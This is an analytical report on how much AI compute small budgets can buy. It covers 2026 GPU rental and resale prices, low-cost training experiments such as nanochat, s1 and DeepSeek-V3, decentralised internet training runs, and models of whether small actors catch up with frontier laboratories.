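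a16z, which published the October charts, is an investor in Ornn, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announced. Ornn's own paper, *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, argues that demand for open-weight models extends the useful lives of older GPUs. These interests are a reason to be careful with any single number. They are a poor explanation for the rise in rents as a whole, because the same companies had published falling prices in 2024 and 2025.

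### Used chips

Barkr's resale price index uses a regression that compares each GPU model with itself over time, so a change in the mix of chips on sale does not move the index. The index rose from a base of 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. Used H100s were selling for $25,000 to $30,000 and A100s for $10,000 to $15,000. An actor with $100,000 could have bought three or four H100s, or six to ten A100s.

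Barkr also says that GPUs typically lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold steady for two to four years. This seems inconsistent with an H100 keeping nearly 80% of its value, but the percentages depend on the starting price. H100s sold for over $40,000 on the secondary market in late 2023, and measured from that price they have lost between a quarter and almost 40%.

The V100 is the oldest and cheapest of the three generations. Microsoft retired its V100 servers in September 2025, after about seven and a half years by Barkr's count. The chip remained in demand because it can still run some medium-sized language models. In October 2026, the version with 32 gigabytes of memory sold at a premium of about $200, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

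The lowest listed rental price is a poor basis for estimating what a budget can buy, because it may be for a single machine that its owner can withdraw at any moment. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which shows the lowest price across more than 35 providers, listed a V100 at 5.3 cents an hour, a rate at which $1,000 would buy more than two years of continuous use. The same page listed an H100 at 15.8 cents an hour, about a seventeenth of the average price of completed H100 rentals a few weeks later.

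### Comparing an A100 with an H100

An older chip can cost less per hour than a newer one but more for the same work. A fair comparison of two generations requires rents from the same place and date. SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* gives such rents for the Shanghai region in the week ending 24 September 2026. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s rented for 37,500 yuan a month, and one with eight H100s for 82,500 yuan. Export controls distort the level of Chinese prices, so the ratio between the two rents, 2.2, is more useful than the rents themselves. The midpoints of Barkr's price ranges for used chips give the same ratio.

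| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU-hour | 6.5 yuan | 14.3 yuan |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP per yuan | 1.7 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Hourly rent per gigabyte of memory | 0.08 yuan | 0.18 yuan |
| Data read from memory per yuan | 1,130 terabytes | 840 terabytes |

Renting an A100 costs less than half as much per hour as renting an H100. But the H100 is 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so each FLOP costs about 44% more on the A100. Someone training a model would normally do better with the H100, even on a small budget. Owners of A100s also pay more for electricity for the same amount of computation, because the A100 uses about 1.8 times as much power per unit of peak speed.

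The A100 is better value than the H100 when compared on memory. Both chips have 80 gigabytes, but each gigabyte costs less than half as much on the A100. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on either chip. If it serves one user at a time, its speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read the parameters from memory, and the A100 reads about a third more data for the same money. Once many users share the model, arithmetic speed matters more and the advantage shifts back towards the H100.

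The H200's resale price shows how much buyers now pay for memory. The chip has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes), and Barkr says it can resell for twice as much. At twice the price, it provides half the peak FLOP per dollar, so it would look like a poor purchase by that measure.

The A100's price per FLOP has fallen little relative to the H100's since the H100 came out. At launch, the H100 was marketed as having three times the power of an A100 at twice the price, according to Latent Space. A FLOP therefore cost about 1.5 times as much on the A100, and the ratio is almost the same in 2026.

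### What a quoted price leaves out

On-demand H100s stayed sold out from February 2026 until at least April. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small cluster by industry standards, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Some tenants were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. In China, one customer offered well above the market rate for H100s in early September and still found none, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*.

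These accounts mostly concern people looking for whole servers or clusters. Hobbyists who wanted one GPU for a weekend may have had less trouble, because they could use marketplaces where individuals rent out their machines.

Providers also used the shortage to demand better terms for themselves. Some of the larger GPU cloud companies stopped renting out single servers. CoreWeave, one of the biggest, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. SemiAnalysis's contract prices are for customers who pay 25% in advance. At $2.35 an hour per chip, a three-year contract for one server of eight H100s comes to about $494,000, of which $124,000 would be due at the start. An actor with $100,000 could not pay the deposit. An actor with $10 million could meet these terms, but would be committed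 to the same chips for three years while better ones came out.

### Whether the shortage will last

GPU shortages have ended before, and the H100 went from shortage to glut and back within about three years. It first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and prices then rose sharply as investors poured money into AI start-ups. By October 2024 there was a glut, and Latent Space advised most people not to buy H100s because they could rent them at close to cost. Rents kept falling through the spring and summer of 2025 and then steadied, according to an earlier edition of a16z's *Charts of the Week*. They later rose so much that Latent Space revised its view in *H100 prices are melting UP*.

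Rents may have changed direction again in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises the report, one executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then rebounded slightly. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

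Most of this evidence concerns Blackwell chips, but the H200 may be affected too. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, and that SpaceX was looking for new tenants at around $5 an hour when Ornn's price was $6.53. The shortage had arisen partly because laboratories kept renewing their leases on old clusters. If others follow Anthropic, many older chips could return to the market at once.

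In the longer run, competition from new chips should push down rents for older ones. Once new chips are plentiful, few customers will pay more per FLOP for an H100 than for its successors, unless they need its memory. Owners can cut prices a lot, since at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs roughly 13 cents an hour, a small fraction of the October rent. An owner who has already paid for the chip would rather accept a low rent than leave it idle.

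The main uncertainty is how long new chips will stay scarce. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supplies to stay tight through 2027, and the memory manufacturer Micron expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and 2028. According to Tunguz (2026), Bank of America projects that demand for AI compute will exceed supply through 2029. An estimate of what a small actor could afford in 2027 should therefore start from current rents and contract terms, even if November's weaker prices continue. For the mid-2030s, the trend in new chips is a better guide, because a shortage would have to last a decade to cancel out that trend.

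## Experiments in training models on small budgets

Prices and rents determine how many chip-hours a budget buys, and completed training runs show what people have achieved with those hours. The longest record of such runs is for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, has several times trained models as capable as GPT-2 and published the cost.

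### The falling cost of GPT-2

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, estimates that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 accelerators running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He based this estimate on a Reddit thread and a model card, so OpenAI may have paid a different amount. In 2024 he reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on one server of eight H100s for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. His later project, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), trains a model with a more modern design until it beats GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks.

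| Date | Hardware | Hours | Cost | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 32 TPU v3s | 168 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 | – |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s | about 12 | $288 | slightly above GPT-2's |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 | 0.2626 |

The October 2025 figures come from the software developer Simon Willison (2025). According to RepoPilot, the last record dates from 14 March, and its "autoresearch" label on the leaderboard suggests an automated search for better settings. The record's CORE score comes from Apidog.

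Karpathy used the same type of server from 2024 onwards, so the effects of hardware and software are easy to separate for those years. Training time fell by a factor of 14.5, while the server's hourly price fell by only 14%, from $28 to $24. Nearly all of the 17-fold fall in cost therefore came from better software, algorithms and data. Switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset alone cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

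The 64-fold fall between 2019 and 2024 is harder to divide between hardware and other causes, because the chips changed too. If hardware improved by 30% to 50% a year, as new chips did, it accounts for a factor of 4 to 8 over five years, which leaves a factor of 8 to 17 for everything else. This split is approximate, since some of the software gains need newer chips. FlashAttention 3, which speeds up one of the main steps in a language model, works only on the H100's generation of chips.

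A separate experiment supports the idea that software matters this much. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three published techniques together let a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 reach the same error with about 3.5 times less compute.

Karpathy's script is public, so anyone who can rent the server can repeat his result. At the median advertised H100 rate of October 2026, $3.53 an hour, the 1.65-hour run would cost about $47, and $1,000 would pay for 21 runs. The January version would cost $86 at the same rate. Two months of work on software and data therefore lowered the cost by much more than the rise in rents increased it.

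These costs exclude the work of developing the training recipe. Karpathy tried many ideas in five-minute runs on smaller models, and the cloud company Lambda supplied compute for the project. The resulting model is also very weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. The January run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP at roughly 50% utilisation.

### Pre-training on academic hardware

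In 2024 many academics assumed that they could not do any pre-training, the long first stage of training before fine-tuning. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues tested this assumption in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), using one to eight GPUs, the range that academics typically told them they could use. They timed a few training steps for each model and used these to estimate how long the full original run would take. The table gives their results for two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with the machine prices they found at the time.

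| Machine | Approximate price | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | $4,000 | 109 days | 7,157 days |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 days | 220 days |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 days | 170 days |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 days | 69 days |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 days | 32 days |

Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues needed 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. They used freely available methods that make better use of the chips, such as faster code for common operations and ways of splitting a model's data between GPUs to save memory. Without these methods, the same machine would have taken 41 days.

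They also compared their timings with estimates based on peak speed, the kind of calculation used to convert a budget into compute. Untuned training took six times as long as estimated, which is equivalent to a utilisation of about 17%, below the usual range of 20% to 60%. A small actor who runs standard software without tuning it may therefore get less than half the compute predicted by an estimate that assumes 40% utilisation.

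Khandelwal and colleagues did not train the models to completion and used random data for the timings, so their results measure training speed, not how well the models perform. They also kept each model's original recipe, which excludes the improvements in algorithms and data that helped nanochat most.

Training Pythia-1B on H100s costs $600 by one estimate, which assumes the owner keeps the machine busy for five years. Renting H100s for the same 768 GPU-hours at the rate advertised in October 2026 would cost about $2,700.

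In September 2026, Marin, a project to develop AI models in public for academic research, began a much larger open run. It started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at each step, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $4 million of H100 time at the March contract price. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the family foundation of Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, donated the compute. Open Athena expected pre-training to finish on 1 December. Few researchers can attract donations like this, but those who can have access that would not be predictable from hardware prices.

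### Adapting a model someone else trained

Fine-tuning produces the most striking results per dollar. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers. Training the resulting model, s1-32B, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $24 at the October 2026 rate.

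| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | o1-preview (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 59.6% | 73.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there was from 8 correct answers to 17. The science result is the better guide to how far s1-32B was from a leading model, because o1-preview stayed well ahead on that test.

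The $24 covers only the last step of training, since Alibaba had already paid to train the base model. At the March 2026 contract price, training a 32-billion-parameter model costs about $320,000 per trillion tokens. Developers were already using many trillions of tokens when the *s1* paper came out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released a month earlier, was trained on 14.8 trillion.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write a worked answer to each. To discard questions that were too easy, they had two Qwen models attempt them and Anthropic's Claude grade the attempts. Claude also sorted the questions by topic. Choosing 1,000 examples at random instead gave much worse results. A team repeating the whole project would have to pay for all these model calls, and the companies would have to allow them.

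The team graded only 53.6% of the final worked answers as correct. Training on so many wrong answers is unlikely to have taught Qwen much new mathematics. More likely, it taught the model to use knowledge it already had by reasoning at greater length. If so, the same $24 spent on a weaker base model would achieve far less.

Part of s1-32B's score also came from a trick used when running the model. When the model tried to stop reasoning, the team added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) finds that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning with this method comes from comparing full answers with ones the experimenter cut short. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning (training by trial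 and error), do improve beyond their earlier best when they reason for longer. Imitating a teacher model brought s1-32B close to the teacher's AIME score of 60% at low cost, but a small actor who relies on imitation needs someone else to build a better model first.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek-V3 drew wide attention because it performed about as well as leading closed models at a reported training cost of $5.576 million. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at each step. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost:

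| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's chip-hours are plausible. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb, which over those hours is 35% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so it did not need unusually high utilisation. It needed fewer hours mainly because of the model's design. Josephson notes that Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. He attributes the difference to techniques that mostly work best at large scale.

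DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. If the project used 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues estimate for other developers, that compute would cost $6.7 million to $22 million at the same hourly rate. Staff and data preparation would add to that. The table also has no entry for training DeepSeek's R1-series reasoning model, whose outputs the company used in V3's post-training. V3 resembles s1-32B in this respect, except that DeepSeek owned the model that produced the outputs.

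The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the $250,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues quote for a machine with eight H100s, a similar cluster would cost about $64 million, not counting the building or the network between machines. As with GPT-4's hardware, only part of that cost counts toward one training run, but the owner has to raise the full amount upfront.

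Renting avoids that only if someone will rent out 2,048 connected chips for the 57 days the job takes. Under the contract terms of March 2026, a customer would have had to rent them for a year at $2.35 per chip per hour, or $42 million in total. A 25% advance payment would be $10.5 million. An actor with $10 million therefore couldn't pay the deposit on an equivalent cluster, even though its budget is almost twice DeepSeek's headline cost.

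Such an actor could instead rent about 320 chips for a year, for $6.6 million. The model would then be finished about ten months later than on the larger cluster, which is a long delay in this field.

### Training on scattered machines over the internet

People who cannot afford a cluster could try to pool their computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "decentralised training" only for runs in which a community contributes the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. It uses "distributed training" for one organisation's run across several sites. Most of the runs described here fall between the two, because a company organises them.

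The main obstacle is communication between machines. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every batch, all the machines exchange the changes they have calculated. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. The whole training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

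Low-communication methods reduce communication between machines in two ways. First, the machines can exchange changes to the model less often. In DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before the machines average their accumulated changes. Second, they can send less each time by rounding the numbers to a few bits and sending only the largest changes. Each machine records what it left out and adds it to later messages, so the information arrives late but isn't lost.

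Training with DiLoCo loses some quality because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one machine to eight is roughly equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI calculates that if this pattern held for 10,000 machines, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

The most impressive public result so far is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Each participant alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging changes for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The software compressed the changes more than 146-fold before they were exchanged. The 94.5% figure is not utilisation, because a busy chip can still run well below its peak speed. The table compares the model with two earlier internet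 runs and two models from conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The compute figures are calculated using the rule of thumb.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
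| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both cluster-trained models on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B's newer data may have made up for some of the quality lost to compression. The result is still strong evidence that slow connections no longer rule out training a model of this size.

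The run is weaker evidence that poor actors can take part. Each participant was expected to provide at least eight B200s, and a server with eight costs far more than $100,000. About 17 participants contributed at a time, and a blockchain network paid them. The same compute on rented H100s would cost about $800,000 at the March contract price, so the run divided a large cost among well-equipped contributors without reducing it.

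Pluralis, another company in the field, has gone further in using cheap hardware by splitting the model between machines, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. In June 2026 it ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of the approach.

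Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second links. Parameter counts alone do not show which run used more compute. In March 2026 the company was only starting to retrain the model publicly, and it promised to release the weights and benchmark results.

All these runs used far less compute than frontier models. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest training runs conducted over the internet at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The compute used in internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch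 AI doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, had enough processing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B but still well short of the frontier.

Leading companies can also adopt any method that works. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce how many are needed, so the companies with the most chips should keep their lead.

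### Whose results get published

A group that spends $50,000 on a model that doesn't work has little reason to write about it. The nanochat leaderboard lists only the runs that set a record. Some successes go unreported too, since a criminal gang with a useful model would keep quiet, but unreported failures are probably much more common. Published runs are good evidence of what is possible on a budget, but they don't reliably indicate what a typical buyer of the same chip-hours would get.

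Skill accounts for much of the difference in what small budgets achieve. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training took 2.3 times as long with a middling choice of memory-saving settings as with the best choice, and 4.7 times as long with the worst. With the middling settings, $1,000 of chip time achieves what an expert could do with about $430. Anyone repeating a known result exactly can avoid most of this loss by using published code. But Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones, so a newcomer who wants something different has to pay for new experiments.

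Most of these projects also aimed to match older models. It took five years for the cost of training a GPT-2 to fall below $1,000, and Covenant-72B in 2026 roughly matched a model that Meta had released in 2023. These dates show when a level of performance became cheap to train from scratch, which can be long after it became cheap to obtain. OpenAI put GPT-2's parameters online in 2019, so anyone could download the model for free.

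## Mathematical models of how small budgets catch up

Experiments like Karpathy's show how cheaply someone can match a model from several years ago. Small actors may still not be getting closer to the frontier, because the leading laboratories also benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and they keep raising their budgets. Researchers have built several mathematical models to study whether small actors catch up. Much of their disagreement is about how much an actor with little compute gains from better algorithms.

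### Old capabilities spread, but leaders reach new ones first

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, every gain in efficiency produces both an access effect and a performance effect. They illustrate the access effect with ImageNet, where the cost of reaching the same accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. Two trends they cite explain most of this 200-fold drop. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, for a factor of 4, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, for a factor of about 40. An analyst who looked only at hardware prices would have predicted a cost of about $250 in 2021, 50 times the actual cost.

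Because the performance effect also helps the leaders, small actors can improve a great deal and still stay behind. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, and a capability that none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it, then the company, then the individual. By then, the same improvements have given the other two capabilities well beyond it. If everyone's budget stays constant and everyone benefits equally from new methods, they reach every new capability in the same order, with the largest investor first.

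Neither condition holds in practice, and leaders benefit in both cases. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about 20 times Lambda's estimate for GPT-3. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni's analysis of 809 language models. Scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but proprietary techniques and algorithmic progress mattered considerably below it. A budget is therefore a less reliable guide to a small actor's capabilities than to a leading laboratory's.

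Small actors can close the gap if performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains a leader almost nothing, while falling costs let everyone else reach the same level. In financial trading, however, even a tiny lead can decide who makes the money, so a leader can keep winning as the gap shrinks. Pilz and colleagues leave open how quickly the lead shrinks, because their equations assume only that efficiency improves over time, without specifying the shape of the curve.

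### A gap that widens and then closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, choose a specific curve and conclude that small actors eventually catch up. They measure performance by a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and use an empirical relationship between loss and training compute:

L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is reducible, and falls by only 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

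Their small actor spends $1,000 on training, year after year, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the start. The leader starts with the same budget but increases it. The model has three annual growth rates:

- Hardware gives 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much.
- The leader's spending grows 3.57-fold. This figure comes from dividing the fivefold annual growth in the compute of large models by the 1.4 for hardware.

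The small actor's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. Let *a* and *b* be the natural logarithms of these two rates, 1.37 and 2.64, and let α be the exponent 0.155. Both actors start with a reducible loss of 0.85, so after *t* years the gap between them is:

gap = 0.85 × (e^(−αat) − e^(−αbt))

The gap is widest when its derivative is zero, which happens at:

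t = ln(b ÷ a) ÷ (α(b − a)) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Small actor's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

After ten years, the leader has over 300,000 times as much effective compute as the small actor, yet the gap between their losses is less than half its peak. The leader has so little reducible loss left that more compute barely lowers it.

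The cycle starts when the small actor's budget is state of the art. Gundlach and colleagues date this to 2017 for $1,000, so the leaders' advantage over a $1,000 model would have peaked in about 2020. For GPT-2's budget, which they put at $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the peak came in the early to mid 2020s. The formula for the peak does not include the starting budget, so a larger budget goes through the same cycle but starts later.

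The prediction that the gap eventually closes is more robust than the prediction of when. Using an older estimate of the relationship between compute and loss, with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, moves the gap's peak to nine or ten years. Changes in the leader's spending matter less. If its investment stops growing after five years, the gap hardly changes, because the leader was already gaining little from spending more.

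Gundlach and colleagues also model a user who runs models without training them. With a fixed budget per token, this user can run a model whose effective size grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap closes much faster than in training and disappears once the user can afford to run the best model available.

The evidence they collected on real models is mixed. The gap in scores between the best models overall and the best models at a fixed low price narrowed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For open models of a fixed size, which they used as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Their equation predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters should peak around 2027, but the largest gap in the data came in 2023 and 2024.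 They call this evidence inconclusive.

### Whether loss measures the right thing

At the peak, a gap of 0.20 means the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 22% higher on average. After ten years, the difference is about 9%. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a couple of sentences are still enough.

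Gundlach and colleagues question loss as a measure of ability for several reasons. Few of the tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Tasks with several steps also preserve the leader's advantage for longer, since a model has to get every step right. Competition could preserve it too, because an opponent can look for situations that a weaker model handles badly.

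They are especially unsure about reinforcement learning. Their argument depends on models converging on a fixed target, the distribution of human text. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data made by other models, can acquire skills that human text does not contain, so there may be no fixed target. This is a serious limitation in 2026 because developers get much of their progress from training after the initial stage.

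*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures of performance lead to convergence. The earlier paper's three authors also worked on this one. It defines a metric as "meek" if the gap between two actors shrinks to zero even when one actor's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's, and as "mighty" otherwise. Any metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance rises smoothly with compute and never falls. A metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log(log C).

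Whether two models converge depends on the metric. In the table above, the gap in loss closes while the ratio of the two losses keeps growing. The ratio matters if errors have serious consequences. Fogelson and colleagues show that the error rate on a task is roughly proportional to the reducible loss once errors are rare, and that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. The length of task that a model can finish at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If these approximations held, the leader after ten years could handle tasks about seven times as long as the small actor could, and its advantage would still be growing.

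In chess, engines with more compute keep beating engines with less, but any budget smartphone can defeat a world champion. A small actor has therefore caught up completely if it only wants to beat people, but it never will if it has to beat the best engine. Whether small actors can catch up on other tasks likewise depends on whether some level of performance is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities have such a level, including reliably guiding a novice through a harmful procedure. The number of targets that someone can attack at once does not.

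Even for meek metrics, the gap usually grows before it shrinks, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time. Their theorems describe what happens eventually, so they may not help much with planning for the next five years.

### Algorithms that help large budgets more

The loss model assumes that the small actor makes the same algorithmic progress as the leader, 2.8-fold a year. That figure comes from a study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the same group that produced the loss model, challenges the assumption by testing where those gains came from.

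Researchers began with a small language model and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold, apparently because several changes fixed the same problems.

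They then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with compute. For most changes, the gains did not grow. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, the difference would have been about 77-fold.

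Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, made up as follows:

| Source of gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | No |

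The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at less than 100-fold. At 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over a decade. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. Josephson similarly found in the GPT-2 experiments mentioned earlier that scale-dependent improvements could save a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough compute to use them.

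The finding about scale is more secure than the exact figures. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at larger scales, and better settings might narrow the gap. The team did not test improvements in training data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes an earlier version, attributed 91% of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes, so their share has barely changed in revision.

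The mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model is active for each token, may be another change that favours scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume it saves a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree on the size of the saving, but in both it grows with compute.

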